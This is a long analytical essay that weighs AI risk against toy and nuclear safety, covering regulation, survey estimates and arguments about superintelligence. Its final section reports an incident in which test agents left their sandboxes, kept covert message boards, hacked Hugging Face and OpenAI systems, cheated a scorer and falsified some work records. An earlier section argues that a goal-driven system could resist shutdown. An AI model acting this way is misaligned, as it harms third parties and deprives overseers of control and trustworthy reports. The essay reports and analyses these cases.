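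They propose regulating the companies. A law might apply, for example, to any firm that spends more than a billion dollars a year on AI research and development. It could then cover things that testing a model would miss, such as how the firm vets employees and protects valuable algorithms from theft. They note that a manufacturer seldom does anything that makes a medicine riskier after it has left the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight.

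In this respect a conventional toy is like the medicine, and a chatbot running on its developer's servers is more like the bank account. This is a good reason not to rely on a single test before sale, but a weaker reason to do without testing, because a law aimed at companies could still require it. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach is compatible with strict requirements as well as mild ones.

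### Whether toys are still more regulated

In the debate with Ball, Tegmark claimed that a company could legally release a superintelligence without meeting any safety requirements. By December 2026 that was no longer quite right, even in the United States.

Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

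SB 53 does not require developers to pass a test or obtain anyone's approval. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not. Another Californian bill, SB 813, was closer to toy testing as introduced in 2025. It proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and that developers who volunteered for certification gain some protection in court.

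New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original text lacked "adequate specificity", the legislature amended it to be closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the two laws still differ, because New York requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days, and lets a new state office write further rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped third-party audits.

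At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, Forbes reported that month. An external auditor would go beyond what California requires, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 belongs to the same family of product-safety laws as the EU's toy rules. The provider of a high-risk AI system must assess it against legal requirements, sign a declaration that it meets them and add a CE mark. National authorities can order a recall.

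Under Article 6 of the Act, AI in a toy counts as high-risk only if toy law requires an outside body to assess the toy, and either the AI is a safety component of the toy or the toy is itself an AI system. Many toys would fall outside the category because European toy law usually doesn't require an outside assessment. A talking bear is harder to classify, because a safety component includes any part whose failure endangers health, and lawyers could argue about whether that covers a chatbot that tells a child where to find knives.

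The high-risk duties for AI in products such as toys will not begin until 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2027. A stricter rule in the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI that exploits a child's age to distort the child's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

The Act's rules for frontier models differ from the rules for toys. A general-purpose model needs no CE mark or certificate. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

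| | Toy maker, US | Toy maker, EU | Frontier developer, US states | Frontier developer, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before sale or release | Accredited laboratory tests the toy | Maker assesses the toy; outside body only if standards leave a gap | Developer publishes a summary of its own risk assessments | Developer evaluates the model, including by simulated attacks |
| Fixed safety limits | Yes, such as 90 parts per million of lead in paint | Yes, in standards and chemical bans | No; developer sets its own thresholds | No numerical limits |
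| Reporting of incidents | Immediately | Immediately, if the toy poses a risk | Within 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; 72 hours in New York from 2027 | Without undue delay |
| Withdrawal | Recall, usually negotiated with the regulator | National authorities can order a recall | No recall power in SB 53 | European Commission can order a recall |

Frontier developers now have some duties that no toy maker has, such as publishing a plan for catastrophes, but the toy comparison still holds on independent testing, the point that matters most to those who use it. An American toy maker cannot legally sell a toy until an independent laboratory has tested it, while a frontier developer can test its own model, judge the results acceptable and release it. The gap is smaller in Europe, where toy makers and AI developers both do much of their own checking, but only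 toy makers have fixed limits to meet.

American toy companies must report a dangerous defect even if it has injured nobody. Under SB 53, AI developers must report losing control of a system mainly when somebody dies or is injured. The main exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report an AI system that broke into a company and caused $100 million of damage. Such a rule lacks much of the early warning that makes toy reporting useful.

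### Toys with built-in chatbots

Some companies now sell dolls, bears and small robots that use an AI chatbot to talk with children. The American toy standard covers small parts, magnets and chemicals, so these toys can pass every physical test no matter what the chatbot says to a child.

In 2025 the consumer group PIRG tested conversations with four chatbot-powered toys for children between 3 and 12. Some discussed sexual topics at length or explained where to find matches and knives, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. A day after the report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of a teddy bear called Kumma, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear. According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025), FoloToy later sold a changed version, which PIRG found no longer taught children to light matches.

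PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which their sellers market for children as young as three, had sexually explicit conversations with the researchers. The bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40, according to KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's then removed their listings for the toys PIRG flagged.

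Accounts of the other five toys differ. National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety* (2026) mentions only two toys that helped testers find dangerous household items. Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao* (2026), a Vietnamese article that cites PIRG's Maryland branch, reports that all seven did. The higher count may include toys that gave only milder answers about where households keep bleach or batteries.

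The hazard in these cases is like that of a toy. A bad conversation affects one child or one family, testers can reproduce it, and the seller is easy to find. Companies also responded much as toy makers do after a recall, by withdrawing a product and changing it. The toy argument would be very strong if it concerned only these products.

Even here, some hazards would escape a typical laboratory test.

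- A ten-minute test would have missed the failures of both the bunny and the panda.
- The panda remembers earlier conversations, and switching it off did not restore its safeguards. A small child could therefore inherit the results of an older sibling's conversation, which a new toy in a laboratory would not have.
- Companies can change the chatbot remotely after the test, without touching the toy.
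- Harm may come from a toy that works as designed. An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) describes a University of Cambridge study in which children played with an AI toy called Gabbo. It did not talk about drugs, but one girl told it that she loved it, and childcare workers feared that children would see such toys as social partners. Finding out whether this harms children would take years of observation.

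A test of the toy would also cover only one use of the model inside it, and would reveal little about the model's most dangerous abilities. PIRG's R.J. Cross said in WTKR's *New report warns parents about popular holiday toys* that these toys run the same chatbots that adults use, and that another company is responsible for making them suitable for children. A toy bear might refuse every question about matches while the same model, in other software, helps someone attack a computer network.

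California banned toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 rather than wait for a test. SB 867, signed in September 2026, prohibits their manufacture and sale from January 2027 until January 2031. Filters and parental controls do not make such a toy legal, according to National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026). Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced the bill, wants to apply toy safety standards to the technology inside toys and describes the ban as a pause to get the protections right, according to his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*.

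The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that a blanket ban denies children useful technology and discourages investment and innovation. Kumma's improvement somewhat supports this objection, because a maker that can't expect to sell its product has little reason to fix it. A separate California law, SB 1119, is closer to a testing requirement. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children’s Online Privacy Laws* (2026), it requires annual risk assessments for companion chatbots directed at children and, from January 2029, independent safety audits.

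### Why nobody can recall published weights

OpenAI could act against FoloToy within a day because it controlled FoloToy's access to its models. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can suspend a customer, fix a fault for every user at once or switch the model off. This works better than a toy recall, which depends on parents reading a notice.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Anyone can download the files, run them on private hardware, share copies and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If somebody later discovers a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. Theft of unpublished weights would create the same problem, which is why SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect their weights.

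Even a partial recall reduces the danger from toys, but deleting 99 out of 100 copies of a model's weights may achieve almost nothing. The owner of the last copy can easily make more, and a single copy may be enough for a serious crime. The European Commission can legally order the recall of a general-purpose model, but in practice its order would reach the developer and the websites that host the files, but not the private computers that already hold them.

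Without the option of a recall, tests before release have to catch every serious danger, and no accepted test can yet do that. Ball proposes putting controls at physical bottlenecks instead, because governments find it very hard to regulate digital information. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever AI model the customer used. This is a sensible precaution against an engineered virus, but it would not stop a cyberattack, which doesn't require DNA or a laboratory.

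## How severe and how likely: toys, nuclear war and superintelligence in numbers

The evidence about harm differs between toys, nuclear weapons and superintelligence. For toys, officials can count deaths and injuries. For nuclear weapons, researchers have evidence from two bombed cities and computer models of larger wars. For superintelligence, they have only people's judgements about the future, some of them collected in careful surveys. People can express all three kinds of evidence as percentages, but a percentage alone doesn't show whether it came from death certificates or a guess.

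### What nuclear weapons have done and could do

The death toll from the only wartime use of nuclear weapons, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, is uncertain by about a factor of two. American estimates from the 1940s come to about 110,000 deaths in the two cities by the end of 1945, while a later Japanese-led study arrived at about 210,000.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that nine countries held about 12,200 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, about 9,600 of them in military stockpiles. The total in the mid-1980s was about 70,000. Many of today's warheads are several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so a nuclear war could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people directly through blast, fire and radiation.

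Famine could kill far more people. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out, and blocks sunlight for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the effect on food in a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*. They modelled how six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, would change the weather, how that weather would affect crops and fisheries, and how many people each country could still feed. In the model, the smallest amount, from a limited war between India and Pakistan, left about 255 million people without food after two years. A larger war between the same countries could kill more than two billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia more than five billion.

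These figures assume that international trade in food stops and that farmers adapt very little. They also depend on how much soot rises high into the atmosphere, which is the most disputed step. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that little soot would rise high enough to cool the planet for long. Alan Robock and other nuclear-winter researchers objected that the simulation used an American suburb, which has much less to burn than a dense Asian city, and that it stopped too early. Reisner's group added more fuel to the simulation and reached much the same conclusion. Evidence from the two bombed cities is inconclusive, because Hiroshima developed a firestorm and Nagasaki, which is hillier, did not.

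In June 2025, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, an independent review requested by the US Congress. The review sets out scenarios of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and of a single detonation for future studies to use. The committee noted that many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than now exist, and that some had assumed countries would fire everything they had, when about half is more likely. It found that the fires, their smoke and the response of human societies were among the least certain parts of the sequence. Past fires may be a poor guide because cities now contain different materials, and nobody knows how rubble burns compared with standing buildings.

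The committee ran no models, did not connect its scenarios to outcomes, and had no mandate to study fallout, so its review neither confirms nor refutes the estimate of five billion deaths. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided. The estimate is best read as the death toll if a large war produces as much soot as the pessimists expect and governments respond badly.

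### Why most analysts expect survivors

Even in the worst case Xia and colleagues modelled, about a billion people survive. Most likely targets are in the Northern Hemisphere, and the oceans would soften the cooling in the south. In the model, Australia could still feed its own population. Fallout is deadly near the explosions, but its radiation falls about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After two weeks, it is about a thousandth of what it was after one hour.

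Extinction also requires killing almost everyone. A war that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave eight million people, roughly as many as lived on Earth when farming began. For humanity to survive, they would need to find each other, grow food and have children, which is much easier than keeping an industrial economy running.

There are reasons to be less confident. The National Academies warn that failures could spread through supply chains, finance and communications, and that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the first explosion to the effects on society. No model includes all these interactions. Civilisation might also collapse and never recover, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if some people survived. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord included that possibility in *The Precipice* (2020) and still put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000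 over the next century.

The 2023 statement on AI risk listed nuclear war alongside extinction from AI. Nuclear war is a good benchmark for how many people a technology could kill within a few years, but a weaker one for extinction, because most people who have studied nuclear war think humanity would probably survive it.

### The chance of a nuclear catastrophe

We can infer little about the likelihood of nuclear war from the 81 years without a nuclear attack since Nagasaki. Suppose the chance of an attack is the same every year and independent of earlier years. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record then rules out only yearly chances above about 3.6%. A yearly chance of 3.6% gives about a 97% chance of at least one attack over a century. The record is therefore compatible with an attack this century being almost certain or very unlikely.

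Researchers have estimated the risk of nuclear war by surveying experts and forecasters. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a survey on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median nuclear expert put it at 5%, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predicting events in general, at 1%.

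The same institute had already asked about nuclear weapons and AI together, with the same definitions for both. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in the tournament between June and October 2022, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

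| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | about 1 in 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 8% | 0.55% | about 1 in 15 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 1 in 6 |
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |

The last column divides one median by another, so it is only a rough guide to what any single forecaster believed. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe, and the experts thought the reverse, but both groups thought an AI catastrophe would be much more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone.

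The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' views closer together, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that it didn't. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been settled, and the groups had done about equally well. Both had underestimated how fast AI would progress. These results weaken the case for simply trusting the superforecasters' lower figures, but being wrong about the speed of AI does not show that a forecaster is wrong about extinction. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it expects questions that end in 2030 to help show whether people who forecast well over several years hold different views on the long-term risks.

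### Estimates for advanced AI

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about 1 in 10, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. This is one careful person's judgement. The most quoted survey comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it asked them how likely future progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

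The question has no deadline and does not mention superintelligence. It also covers a future in which everyone survives but people have permanently lost control of their affairs, so reports that present researchers' answers as the chance of AI "killing everyone" are wrong.

The median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026) calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. The answers are too spread out for the median to represent a shared estimate.

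AI Impacts published the next round of the survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled, but opinion shifted less than that suggests. People answer such questions in round numbers, and when 51% say 10% or more, a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The answers also predate most of the AI systems in use when the survey was published.

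The newest panel figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute, which questioned AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. The experts answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

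| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid scenario is the closest any of these surveys comes to covering superintelligence. In that scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two thirds of the risk to AI. But these are not extinction figures, and converting them into an overall probability requires an estimate of how likely rapid progress is.

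The panel also forecast much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Forecasters who think extinction is very unlikely may therefore still expect AI to cause a serious disaster.

Some people who work on AI give much higher figures, often over shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Hinton called 10% within a decade a reasonable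 estimate but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

### What moves the survey answers

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and others how likely this was to happen specifically because humans failed to control AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a median of 10% for the second question, twice the median for the first, even though the first question covers every case included in the second. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

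Answers about timing depend even more on how the question is worded. In the latest survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 when asked about automating every occupation, which sounds almost the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, notes a gap of more than 69 years between the answers to two similar questions in the previous round.

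Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same extinction question to people attending a talk on AI risk at Harvard University. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such a talk are more worried than most, and the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

Critics suspect a milder form of the same bias in the AI Impacts surveys. The latest round invited researchers at 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. Those who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method against this and other objections, and Grace and colleagues checked for unequal participation in the 2023 round by comparing response rates across groups. Such checks can rule out some distortions but cannot show what people who did not answer think.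 The bias could also run the other way, because researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to and are probably underrepresented.

As Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words, according to Portfolio. This result is compatible with that of the other survey, because a researcher may think an existential catastrophe is possible and still be more concerned about something else.

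Agreement between answers does not make them accurate either. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among researchers. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and their training data probably included the published results. The models' answers mostly reproduce the human debate with the disagreement averaged out, so they should not count as further evidence.

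Disagreement about AI risk has proved hard to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a debate between 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. After weeks of discussion, the sceptics' median estimate had moved from about 0.1% to about 0.12%, and the concerned group's from about 25% to about 20%. Both groups had read the same arguments, but their medians still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

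### Expected deaths

One way to put the hazards on a single scale is to multiply the probability of an event by the number of people it would kill. Take a chance of extinction of 1 in 10,000 over a century, well below most of the estimates above, and a population of 8 billion:

- 8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000 expected deaths in a century
- 800,000 ÷ 100 = 8,000 expected deaths a year

The United States has about 340 million people, so its share would be about 340 expected deaths a year. Toys are involved in about 18 recorded deaths of American children a year. For superintelligence to cause fewer expected American deaths than toys, the chance of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 190,000 per century.

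Applied to the superforecasters' 2022 medians, the same method gives about 37 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons by 2100 and about 44 million from AI, if every catastrophe short of extinction kills just 10% of humanity. The totals are close, and a less cautious assumption about the death toll of a nuclear catastrophe could easily reverse their order. But AI is the clearer case of a tail risk, because extinction accounts for about two thirds of its total and only about a sixth of the nuclear total.

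### What the average hides

Two imaginary worlds have 8 billion people each. In one, every person has a one-in-a-million chance each year of dying in a household accident, independently of everyone else. In the other, everyone has a one-in-a-million chance each year of dying together. Expected deaths are 8,000 a year in both worlds, and each person faces the same risk.

In the world of accidents, the yearly death toll varies little. Its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 89, so in nearly every year there are between 7,700 and 8,300 deaths. Officials can notice a rise and test remedies. Families can buy insurance, because premiums from the many who are unharmed can cover the few claims.

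In the shared-risk world, almost every year has no deaths. The standard deviation of yearly deaths is 8 million, a thousand times the average. Insurance is useless because nobody would be left to pay or to claim. Years without deaths are also very weak evidence of safety. It would take about three million of them to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance of disaster is below one in a million.

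Toys harm people in separate accidents, while extinction through superintelligence would kill everyone. Nuclear weapons are in between. One detonation could destroy a city and leave the rest of the world to learn from it, while a war with thousands of warheads would harm nearly everyone.

Counting deaths also leaves out the people who would never be born. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and civilisation might continue for a very long time. Philosophers who believe that people who never exist cannot be harmed reject this reasoning. The choice between these views greatly affects how superintelligence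 compares with nuclear war, because nuclear war differs from extinction mainly in leaving survivors. It matters much less to whether superintelligence deserves more attention than toys, because the deaths of living people are enough to settle that question unless the probability of catastrophe is tiny.

### Whether governments should use these probabilities

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They consider three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of human extinction from AI or anything comparable. The second is to calculate it from theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate the risk from an asteroid, but no theory of AI and society would support such a calculation. The third is personal judgement, which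 they think expresses a feeling as a precise number.

They add that nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting such events. Suppose that one forecaster puts the chance of extinction this century at 1% and another at 10%, and the century ends safely. The first gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%, so it is only weak evidence that the first is the better forecaster. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that one person's hunch is not such a reason.

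Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises a different complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment is some evidence against this. Headlines about catastrophe did not reduce people's concern about present harms, though the experiment did not measure how legislators divide their time or money.

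The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that anyone who ignores estimates of the probability still assumes one implicitly. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion a year, or $100 billion over a century, and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If a life is worth $1 million, well below the value American agencies use, the measure's benefits exceed its cost when the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 8,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that. The superforecasters, the less worried group, gave a median estimate of about 1 in 260 in 2022, some thirty times higher.

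This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes we know how much the measure would reduce the risk, which is often harder to estimate than the risk itself. A ban on superintelligence might prevent a catastrophe, or it might leave development to a secret programme with weaker safeguards. If a policy could make things worse, multiplying by a huge number of deaths magnifies its possible harm as well as its possible benefit. The method also needs a lower limit on probability, because anyone can invent a disaster and insist that its probability is not quite zero. Ord put the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about 1 in a million per century, and governments still pay to search the sky for them. This is reasonable because the search is cheap and unlikely to do harm, and astronomers know what to look for.

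Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates cannot determine how strict an expensive policy should be. A figure that could be 0.1% or 20% would support almost any level of strictness. But their argument does not justify acting as if the risk were zero, and a cheap precaution can be worthwhile across nearly the whole range. AI researchers seem to distinguish between the two kinds of policy. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, according to Portfolio, while 34% were most optimistic about faster AI development over the next five years and 34% about slower development.

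## Properties of superintelligence that neither toys nor bombs have

A nuclear catastrophe starts when people decide to use a weapon or make a mistake with one. Many of those who fear superintelligence worry about a disaster that could happen without anyone ordering it. They point to properties that toys and warheads lack, each of which undermines a method of control that works for toys or for warheads. The evidence comes from weaker AI systems, and people disagree about how much it shows.

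### Goals

Toys and nuclear warheads do nothing until somebody uses them. Thieves can steal a warhead and a crew can drop one by accident, but a warhead does not try to escape. A government can therefore contain most of the danger by controlling the people with access.

This would not be enough for a system that pursued goals. *The Problem* argues that a superintelligence would almost certainly pursue them. The essay is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. It uses "goal" to mean only that a system keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term result, whether or not the system feels anything. Long projects run into obstacles, so a system that can finish them must keep adjusting its plans towards the same end. Companies want such systems and train models to become more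 like them. But an attempt to switch the system off or retrain it is also an obstacle, because it makes the system less likely to reach its goal. The system could therefore resist being switched off without any instinct for survival.

The last step is open to question. People carry out long projects and still stop when an employer cancels them, and developers could try to train a system to do the same. MIRI replies that developers cannot reliably choose the goals a system ends up with. Nate Soares, the institute's president, explained why in the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He described modern AI as "grown rather than crafted" because engineers write the program that adjusts a model's weights, but nobody chooses the weights or fully understands them. He compared training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar and fat because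 it led their ancestors to eat well. Humans later invented junk food. A model trained to be helpful might similarly come to pursue something that merely accompanied helpfulness in training, such as approval. Soares said that some chatbots have encouraged users' delusions even though their developers told them not to and the chatbots could describe the right response when asked.

The comparison with evolution has limits, because developers, unlike natural selection, can test a model for unwanted goals and train it again. The comparison helps explain how training could produce the wrong goals, but it can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

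### Abilities found after training

Bomb designers choose a weapon's explosive power and calculate roughly what they will get. AI developers choose the data, the amount of compute and the training method, then test the finished model to find out what it can do. That makes it hard to write a standard like the small-parts test for toys in advance.

Testing weaker models first gives only limited warning of what stronger ones can do. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' general ability with their skill at a simple counting game. The weakest models all played badly, despite small differences in general ability. Above a certain level, more capable models played better, until they reached perfect play. If a dangerous skill follows the same curve, testing a model on the low, flat part gives no warning of what its successor will do.

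The limits on what intelligence can achieve are more reassuring. No amount of intelligence lets a player beat a competent opponent at noughts and crosses, and some dangerous tasks may have similar limits. But nobody knows where those limits are for persuading a guard or planning a cyberattack.

### Copies

Copying a model takes only storage space, plus chips to run the copy, whereas every additional warhead needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium. This is why nobody can recall published weights. Copying also matters when a developer keeps the weights secret, because the developer may run thousands of copies at once.

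Toy accidents are mostly independent, but those copies have the same faults and tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. They can also pass on what they learn to one another. MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people. It concedes that such a nation would not invent things that much faster, because experiments and manufacturing take time. Even so, an inspector who had found one copy would know little about how much work the others were doing.

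### Value in use, and nuclear surety

American officials use the word "surety" for the practices that keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, according to the online defence magazine War on the Rocks. Soldiers guard the weapons, technical systems prevent unauthorised use, and only the president can order a launch. Such strict custody barely reduces a warhead's usefulness to a government, because a warhead deters enemies while in storage.

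AI models earn money when people use them, so companies want to distribute them quickly and widely. War on the Rocks argues that models should have the same surety as nuclear weapons if they are as dangerous as some experts claim, but doubts that this is possible. MIRI gives the extreme example of a superintelligence buried deep underground, with no network connection or human contact. It could do no harm, but it would also be useless, and companies build AI to use it.

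The comparison with nuclear surety fits best before release, when a developer has the only copies of a model and could guard them as closely as a government guards its warheads. Even then, the tasks differ because guards at a weapons depot mainly have to keep people out, while an AI developer must also stop the system from escaping.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI failed to do that. It was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks by running programs and using other tools. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents. To see what the models were capable of, OpenAI left out many of the safeguards it uses in public products.

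OpenAI published a detailed account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published another in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days.

None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also reached the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and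 obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later broke into part of OpenAI's own research network.

METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the automated scorer worked. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, according to OpenAI, but they expected the scorer to reject answers found that way. The version OpenAI was using did not check for this, so the attack did not raise their scores. The agents were looking for a way to get credit for tasks they could not do, so War on the Rocks was wrong to infer from the break-in that the task had been possible after all.

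The incident is good evidence that current containment methods can fail. Nobody told the agents to attack another company, and METR found that some joined in after recognising it was outside their assigned task. Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications, which is worrying because people who supervise AI rely on such records.

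OpenAI's staff also missed several chances to stop the agents, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. One team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. Engineers rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the message board, and restarted the tests without understanding what had happened. The agents soon set up another board. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

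We can learn much less about superintelligence from the incident. The agents got in one another's way, accepted instructions from other agents without good reason, and spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible.

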